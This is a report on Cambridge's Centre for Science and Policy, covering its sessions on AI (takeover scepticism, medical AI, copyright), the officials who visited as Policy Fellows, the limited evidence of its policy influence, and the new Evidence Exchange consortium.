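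Steve Young, an emeritus professor of information engineering, was the most sceptical about an AI takeover. He had wanted to talk to machines since he was a doctoral student in 1975. Hand-written rules failed, so researchers trained systems on examples instead. In the 1990s a speech recogniser had one component for sounds and another, the language model, that guessed the next word from the previous three at most. Neural networks performed worse than a rival statistical method at the time, but overtook it about 25 years later, when computers were faster and there was more data. The breakthrough was the transformer, a network design that doesn't have to process text strictly in sequence and so can use much longer passages. Young thought the resulting models had captured grammar, meaning and the way people use language in context.

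Even so, he thought they would contribute nothing to a takeover of the world, however large they became. In his view, they could not encapsulate knowledge or learn from experience, and scientific progress towards AGI had been minimal. He considered them excellent tools and wanted government to regulate them as such, with the burden on the user rather than the provider.

Much of this is now out of date. By late 2026, language models work on long tasks as agents and have solved famous open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with claims that progress is minimal or that models cannot hold knowledge. Young's point about experience holds up better, because a model in use generally does not retrain itself on what happens to it. But developers now train models on the results of the models' own attempts at tasks, and many systems keep notes from one session to the next. His conclusion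 about takeover relied on what the models could not do, so it has lost most of its support, though this does not show that a takeover is likely.

His proposal on regulation does not depend on those predictions. A hospital knows far more about its patients than a software company does, and the maker of a general tool cannot foresee every use. But a hospital cannot inspect the data behind a model or repair a fault in it. The proposal also does little about the danger that Connolly and Neff described, because someone who wants to deceive voters is unlikely to obey rules for users and is harder to find than a few large providers.

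In another talk that day, Ramit Debnath described using language-processing software on thirteen years of Twitter posts to study conspiracy theories about reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. Believers in Britain connected them to Brexit, those in the United States to freedom and those in India to regional rivalries. He blamed a popular movement for the end of a planned Harvard experiment in Sweden, but that is a poor example of the effects of misinformation, since the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups led the opposition. Alexei Lapkin, a chemical engineer who also spoke that day, wanted AI agents to trace molecules through supply chains so that industry could reuse more of them.

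### Health and copyright in 2025

On 10 March 2025, CSaP held a roundtable with Cambridge's Maxwell Centre on AI ethics in the life sciences and healthcare, prompted by a visit from Reggie Townsend, who leads data ethics at the software company SAS. Neubacher (2025), in *What ethical principles should guide AI development in life sciences and healthcare?*, reports that participants found AI hard to regulate because it changes so quickly. One suggestion was to set different rules for each industry, perhaps keeping generative AI out of healthcare but allowing it where less was at stake. Another was to give AI models labels like the nutrition labels on food.

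Participants also considered making firms prove that a health tool is safe before releasing it, a burden Young had not wanted to place on them. Neubacher calls this self-governance, but it sounds more like how governments license medicines, since the firm would have to satisfy a regulator. The meeting ended in a long argument over whether to permit a tool that works but reflects, and may worsen, existing inequalities.

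In June, Clementine Collett of the Minderoo Centre spoke to Policy Fellows about AI and the novel. The government had proposed letting companies train AI on creative works unless the copyright owner opted out, and critics objected that this protected authors too little and did not make companies disclose their sources. Collett had interviewed authors, publishers, agents, editors and lawyers. She reported that translators, ghostwriters and audiobook narrators were already losing work. Some writers refused to use AI at all, while others traded advice on prompts online. Collett thought the UK could set an international example by protecting its creative industries, according to *AI, copyright, and creativity* by CSaP intern Meg Buckley (2025).

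The most detailed session was a Policy Workshop on AI in cancer care on 8 July, with a Cambridge cancer research institute. Groom (2025), in *The use of AI in cancer care and cancer research*, summarises it without naming speakers. The tools under discussion were at very different stages:

- A national trial will compare five AI tools with specialists at reading breast scans, using nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites.
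- Twenty NHS trusts use a system that checks photographs of skin lesions for cancer, under a conditional approval while more evidence comes in over three years.
- OSAIRIS, which marks out organs and tumours on scans before radiotherapy, saves clinicians about two hours per patient.
- Researchers are using generative AI to turn poor CT images into good ones, so that clinics need fewer slots on scarce high-quality scanners.

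The best argument for using an imperfect system came from kidney cancer. A trial in Yorkshire extended lung scans to include the kidneys and found many abnormalities, but the country has too few radiologists to read the extra images. The AI and the consultants performed similarly, and each found tumours that the other missed. The researchers could use the AI only to set aside scans it rated very likely to be clear, rather than to diagnose cancer. Radiologists would then read the rest, about half the total. The safety of this approach depends on how rarely the AI sets aside a scan that contains a tumour, and the summary gives no figure for this.

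The generative CT tool would have been illegal under the ban suggested in March. It can invent structures that are not in the patient, so participants wanted it to show clinicians which parts of an image were uncertain. They asked whether AI has to outperform doctors before patients will trust it, how staff could avoid relying on it too much, and whether tools built in Cambridge would work in hospitals with worse computers. They had no good figures for what the systems cost to maintain. They preferred "boring but high-value" uses, such as predicting which patients will miss appointments.

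Groom's summary does not mention shared faults or the training of young radiologists, the two dangers the official in the invented case also missed.

The annual conference has covered AI less than it did in 2018. None of the conference sessions listed in CSaP (2025) had AI in its title, and the closest was a panel on disinformation, security and democracy. Two of the ten news items that CSaP listed between mid-March and mid-June 2025 were about AI.

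### Which subjects got the most attention

The table sorts the eleven sessions by subject, counting the 2014 big data workshop as one. It leaves out the two CSER events, on extreme risks and on global risk, because CSaP's accounts of them don't mention AI. It also leaves out the Policy Leaders' discussion of AI, for which CSaP gives no date or speakers.

| Subject | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
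| Use in government and public services | Big data (2014); Continuing Fellows and conference panel (2018); Horn Fellows (2023); health ethics and cancer (2025) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Misuse and misinformation | Future internet (2017); Continuing Fellows (2018); Dowling Fellows (2023) | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| Extreme risk | Horn Fellows and Dowling Fellows (2023) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Other | Cave's talk (2018); safety-critical robots (2023); copyright (2025) | 3 of 11 (27%) |

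The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because three sessions covered two subjects. Even the 18 per cent figure overstates the time spent on extreme risk. Only two of the seven speakers on the Horn day discussed superintelligence or AGI, and Young raised the idea of takeover to dismiss it.

### AI officials among the Fellows

Officials also heard about AI in one-to-one meetings. The most senior example is Sam Cannicott. In 2023 CSaP's *Sam Cannicott* described him as a Policy Fellow who led the Office for AI, which was responsible for the government's white paper on AI regulation. His team was also setting up the Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute. According to a later CSaP profile, he has since become interim director for AI opportunities in the same department.

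Sam Cannicott visited Cambridge before he took charge of the office. CSaP's *Policy Fellowship for Sam Cannicott* dates the visit to May 2022, when he was a deputy director at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that worked with police forces, councils and the Ministry of Defence. He asked how the state should weigh a technology's harms and benefits, and how to balance public benefit against privacy. He also asked whether predictions about people could encourage healthier choices, how consent should work for connected devices in public places, and how open defence and intelligence agencies should be about their AI.

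None of these questions was about extreme risk, but the first research appointment CSaP arranged for Cannicott was 45 minutes with Ó hÉigeartaigh at CSER. CSaP may have been introducing a subject that Cannicott had not raised, but Ó hÉigeartaigh also works on AI governance, so he was a sensible choice for these questions. Cannicott also had appointments with Neff, the technology lawyer Jennifer Cobbe and a campaigner for medical privacy.

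Alex Moltzau, a Norwegian official at the European AI Office, visited in March 2025. He asked how researchers and policymakers would discuss "qualified alerts", which a panel of scientists can send the office under the EU's AI Act when a general-purpose model may pose a large-scale danger. He also asked about regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision. CSaP's *Policy Fellowship for Alex Moltzau* lists an online meeting with Alexandru Marcoci, who studied AI risk and foresight at CSER. Marcoci's grant record at UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, lists one-to-one meetings with senior officials from four departments and counter-terrorism policing in 2024 and 2025. The record links to his CSaP page but contains no statement that CSaP arranged the meetings.

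CSaP's *Tiffany Perry* lists an adviser on national security at the AI Safety Institute as a Junior Policy Fellow. Kate Owen, who runs the Civil Service Commission, the regulator of civil service recruitment, came in February 2026 with questions about using AI in her organisation. Her staff already used it to fill in templates and draft simple documents. She wanted to know whether it could make decisions in ethics cases faster and more consistent, and how much to leave to human judgement. She also worried that automating junior work would remove the jobs in which future senior staff learn. Her programme, CSaP's *Policy Fellowship for Kate Owen*, included Marcoci and Giulio Corsi of CFI.

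Moltzau was applying European law to AI companies, while Owen was deciding what her own staff should do with AI. CSaP scheduled Moltzau to meet nine people outside its own staff, but seven of them were also on Owen's programme a year later. Either few people in Cambridge can advise officials about AI, or CSaP's staff tend to return to people they know.

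## What can be shown about the centre's influence

CSaP's records show thousands of meetings, and nearly all the Fellows who answered its surveys thought them worth the time. Far fewer can name something they did as a result. The evidence that CSaP changed policy comes almost entirely from the participants themselves, and none of it concerns AI policy.

### Four meanings of influence

"Influence" can mean that officials met researchers, that they learned something, that they used it at work, or that a policy changed because of it. Each is harder to prove than the one before. In the invented case of the official regulating an AI system for breast scans, a diary would show that the official met a statistician. To show that the official learned something, an evaluator would have to ask the same questions before and after the meeting. A briefing paper that included the statistician's advice on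 the size of a trial would show that the official used it. To show that the advice changed policy, the evaluator would need drafts of the regulation from before and after the meeting, and some reason to think that nobody else would have given the same advice. The health department has its own statisticians, one of whom probably would have given it.

CSaP has plenty of evidence that meetings took place, and counted 1,225 connections with 470 researchers in 2012/13. It has weaker evidence that participants learned from them, because its published surveys mostly measure satisfaction. According to CSaP, 97 per cent of Fellows that year called the programme good or very good value for money. Fellows also said they were likely to seek advice from academics in future, but they had applied to spend five days talking to academics, so they were probably already inclined to do so.

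### What Fellows said they did

The same annual report contains case studies by Fellows, which CSaP selected. Richard Harries of the communities department described the most concrete results. After his visit he hosted a "Science Day" where outside experts discussed fracking, urban design, social care and waste collection with his colleagues. The Smith Institute for Industrial Mathematics also sponsored an investigation into pooling business rates, a local tax, at a meeting of mathematicians in Bristol. Both count as use because they are specific activities rather than general impressions. Harries did not say what the mathematicians found or whether the department acted on it.

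Ewen McKinnon of the Cabinet Office wrote that insights from his meetings on wellbeing were feeding into international guidance, but did not name the guidance. Elizabeth Surkovic of GO-Science said that academics had briefed her and her colleagues, and that her team was developing some of the ideas in a new area of work.

Graham Pendlebury, who ran greener transport at the Department for Transport, claimed a smaller effect. He had a background in the humanities and used his meetings to test ideas on scientists. Afterwards he consulted academics more widely, including some outside Cambridge and outside the sciences. In February 2013 he moved to local transport. Officials often change jobs and may take what they learned about one policy to another, which makes influence hard to trace.

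### The 2019 study

Musa and Burgess interviewed people on both sides of the meetings. Their study was not fully independent, because they worked at another Cambridge research centre and CSaP had thanked Burgess in 2013 for giving time to its Fellows. It also aimed to find material for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the UK's assessment of university research, which rewards universities for effects outside academia.

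CSaP's staff chose the candidates for interview by reading more than eight years of earlier interviews and surveys and listing about 20 pairs of Fellows and academics whose meetings had led to something tangible. Ten Fellows and eight academics agreed to be interviewed. Some of the others declined because they could not remember any outcome or because their plans had come to nothing. The interviews can therefore show what a successful meeting looks like, but not how often meetings succeed.

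The length of the list gives a rough idea of how often meetings lead to something identifiable. CSaP had taken on 360 Fellows by then, so 20 pairs amount to about one Fellow in 18, or about one meeting in 500 if each Fellow had 25 to 30 meetings. The true rate is probably higher, since people forget, and CSaP routinely surveyed academics only on the evening of the meeting. Even so, most meetings probably lead to nothing that anyone can later identify.

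Some of the centre's successes are impressive. In 2012, Alexander Churchill of the Ministry of Defence met Mike Gregory, a Cambridge engineer who studies how to plan for new technologies. They produced a report under a research contract, and the report contributed to the government's 2015 defence review. Mark Bale of the health department worked with two Cambridge lawyers on patents and genetic tests. Their survey of 1,000 laboratories helped inform policy on the 100,000 Genomes Project, a national programme to read patients' DNA.

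Linda Kahl, an American lawyer, and Jim Haseloff, a Cambridge plant scientist, wrote a standard agreement that lets laboratories share biological materials freely. It had more than 50 signatories by 2019. Kahl is one of the few participants who estimated what would have happened without CSaP. She thought she would have needed a year or two to build the network that the fellowship gave her in weeks.

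Other cases are vaguer. Dudley Hewlett, a government scientist, met the statistician David Spiegelhalter in 2017. The study reports that their conversations fed into the response to the Salisbury poisoning, but not what anyone did differently as a result. Stephen Elderkin of Highways England asked Amanda Prorok, who works on automated transport, whether one system could direct all road traffic, as air traffic control directs aircraft. She reinforced his view that it would be impractical, which may have been useful but left no change for an evaluator to find. Elderkin said it was "difficult to point to exactly what changed".

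Musa and Burgess acknowledged this problem and added that some pairs had worked together before the fellowship and might have continued anyway.

### Evidence from similar schemes

Neither CSaP's surveys nor the 2019 study compares Fellows with similar officials who did not take part. Buckley and Oliver recommend research that starts before a fellowship and follows people long after it. They found that the most common immediate goals of such schemes were to make connections, build skills and start joint projects, all of which a scheme can achieve without changing any policy.

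A larger evaluation covers a scheme that works in the opposite direction, sending researchers into government. For *Stepping Up*, Morris and Tofts (2025) held focus groups with 32 of the 47 researchers in the 2023 round of the UKRI Policy Fellowships and with 21 of their hosts. The researchers spent 12 months in a government department or evidence centre, for at least three days a week. They gained confidence, contacts and a better understanding of government, while their hosts gained analysts and new methods. The results were mostly "developmental, relational and conceptual rather than directly instrumental", meaning that people and their thinking changed more often than policies did. These findings, too, are largely based on the participants' own accounts. The evaluators worked at University College London, which supplied seven of the 47 researchers, more than any other institution.

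If a year inside a department seldom changes policy directly, five days of conversation in Cambridge are unlikely to do so often. The comparison is imperfect, because a CSaP Fellow may have the authority to change a policy, whereas a visiting researcher has to persuade someone who does. CSaP's scheme is also far cheaper. According to *Building bridges between research and policy* (*Evidence & Policy*, 2025), the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) spent £2.5 million on placing 24 researchers in government in the 2021 pilot, or about £104,000 each. A government Fellow's place at CSaP costs £6,400, so it could be good value even if it rarely changes a policy, but nobody has shown that it is. At a 2025 workshop on evaluating fellowships, run by the Universities Policy Engagement Network (UPEN), one participant said it was "easy to count the cost, but hard to show the value".

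### The case of AI

Sam Cannicott's programme shows that officials responsible for AI met Cambridge researchers through CSaP, but it lists only his appointments, not what he learned from them. The closest thing to evidence that such contacts were put to use is a conference called Data for Policy. Zeynep Engin, a Policy Fellow, and Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist, started it after meeting in 2014. By 2019 it was attracting more than 300 people a year and the founders were setting up a journal. The conference covers data science in government, which overlaps with AI, but its existence does not show that the centre changed any policy.

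No known UK AI policy document credits a CSaP meeting, but this is weak evidence that the meetings had no influence, because such documents seldom list the private conversations behind them. A better test is *Existential Risk*, the case study on CSER that Cambridge submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, since a university has good reason to include any influence it can prove. *Existential Risk* credits CSER with the creation of a parliamentary group on future generations, a significant influence on the European Commission's white paper on AI, and changes in how AI companies publish research. It does not mention CSaP. It also leaves out Haydn Belfield's 2018 talk to CSaP's Continuing Fellows, even though Belfield is one of the named researchers and the report he spoke about, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, is central to the case. The form allowed only about 750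 words for the details, so a minor contribution could have been left out. But if a CSaP meeting had helped CSER to change UK AI policy by then, the case study would have been an obvious place to mention it.

Even the influence the case study claims is hard to attribute. It reports that OpenAI delayed publishing some results in early 2019, in line with CSER's recommendation. But OpenAI staff co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, so the advice came partly from the company's own staff.

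CSER could reach the government without CSaP. In January 2021, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues told a House of Lords committee in *Written evidence (RSK0063)* that official risk assessments should be able to handle unprecedented catastrophes. They also wanted the UK to seek international limits on military AI, especially where it might affect nuclear weapons. That September, Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) gave the Cabinet Office similar advice for its national resilience strategy in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*.

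The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had many contacts besides CSaP. Its report on its work in late 2019 and early 2020 lists Belfield's attendance at CSaP's tenth-anniversary reception in Whitehall. It also records that four CSER researchers spoke at the annual conference of the Ministry of Defence's think tank, and that another addressed a closed briefing for MPs on biosecurity.

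In its National AI Strategy, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI, meaning AGI whose goals conflict with people's. Maas and colleagues praised the strategy when they wrote to the Cabinet Office five days after its publication. Cannicott's appointment with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote that submission, came eight months later. The meeting may have taught Cannicott something, but it cannot have first brought the risk to the government's attention.

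### What the Chatham House Rule hides

Suppose an official at a CSaP workshop hears a researcher suggest that regulators should retest medical AI after every software update, and later writes this into a policy. The Chatham House Rule stops the official from crediting the researcher. The researcher may recognise the idea in the published policy, but cannot reveal that the official attended. An outsider sees only the policy and, at best, an anonymised workshop summary.

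The Rule does not account for all the missing evidence, because a department can still announce that a workshop changed its mind, and researchers can publish what they themselves said. But confidentiality also limits evaluations. Morris and Tofts ran their focus groups under the Rule and removed the names of people and organisations from the transcripts. One researcher told them of a lifetime ban on disclosing certain things about a department, but readers cannot tell which department it was or whether the work changed a policy there.

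### How the model has spread

CSaP's Fellows were meeting researchers from other universities by 2012/13, when a group of officials working on cybersecurity and counter-terrorism visited Cambridge, Oxford and London and met researchers from 12 universities. In 2016 CSaP began a trial of a more permanent arrangement, its Affiliate Network, with Southampton and Queen Mary University of London. Centre for Science and Policy's *CSaP Affiliate Network* (2016) announced that King's College London and Sheffield had joined them. Fellows can spend an extra day or two at an affiliated university. According to the University of Southampton's *Partners*, the university's policy unit arranges one-to-one meetings for each visitor, much as CSaP does in Cambridge.

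CSaP's staff have also passed on their methods. In 2022 Nicola Buckley and others wrote a guide for universities that want to host officials, drawing on the experience of 40 staff at five universities. They found that hosting each fellow took 41 to 124 hours of staff time, according to Morris and Tofts. A university without a policy unit might struggle to spare that much time.

Other fellowships resemble CSaP's, but it is not clear that CSaP influenced them. McAlary and colleagues list schemes at Imperial College London, Bath and Manchester, and one in which the government's Policy Insight Unit pairs civil servants with academic mentors. They do not say that any of these copied CSaP. Imperial's AI fellowship, with its training days and research project, differs enough from CSaP's that it may well have developed separately.

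### Evidence Exchange

Evidence Exchange, the largest attempt to extend this kind of work, began on 1 February 2026. It is a consortium led by CSaP, with £3.75 million from the ESRC over three and a half years (Swansea University, 2026). The other universities are King's College London, Edinburgh, Swansea, Queen's University Belfast, Manchester and University College London. CSER is also a member, though the launch announcement does not describe its role. The project partners are UPEN, the Scottish Policy Research Exchange, the Resolution Foundation, which studies living standards, and Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants.

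Cambridge Network lists the planned activities:

- a "Digital Campus" where officials can find exchange schemes and courses;
- professional training for public and civil servants;
- workshops, policy labs and "hackathons" at which officials and researchers develop ideas together;
- longer fellowships and secondments, and a service that matches officials to research projects across the UK;
- more capacity in the nations and regions.

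James Canton of the ESRC said that schemes such as the UKRI fellowships had brought researchers closer to government, but that policymakers had lacked an equivalent way to approach universities. CSaP had offered one since 2011, so only the national scale is new.

The consortium set aside its first six months to consult the research sector and those responsible for training public servants. In mid-2026 McAlary and colleagues said it was still developing what it would offer, so there are no results to judge yet.

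### Who gets access

One objection is that a network built by well-connected universities will mostly help them and the officials who already know them. Six of the seven universities in Evidence Exchange, all but Swansea, belong to the Russell Group of large research universities. Three of the seven (University College London, Cambridge and Manchester) supplied 15 of the 47 researchers in the 2023 UKRI scheme. Large universities employ more researchers, so some of this is to be expected, but they can also better afford staff to arrange participation in such schemes. McAlary and colleagues found that officials' access to expert networks was still uneven. An official who already has a supportive manager and a training budget is better placed to become a Policy Fellow.

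Buckley, who leads Evidence Exchange, says it will let more organisations take part than ever and spread the work across the UK. The regional funding and the Digital Campus both relate to this aim. The campus would help an official in Belfast or Swansea who wants to meet researchers but does not know where to start, though it would do less for someone whose manager will not release them for five days.

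There is also some evidence that wider access would do more good, as well as being fairer. Morris and Tofts found that universities with established policy units sometimes gained less from an individual fellow than universities that had little in place but had strong support from their leaders. To find out whether Evidence Exchange widens access, the ESRC could ask it to publish how many participants come from universities outside the consortium, how many officials work outside Whitehall, and how many had no academic contacts when they joined. The last figure can't be reconstructed later, so the consortium would have to collect it as people sign up.
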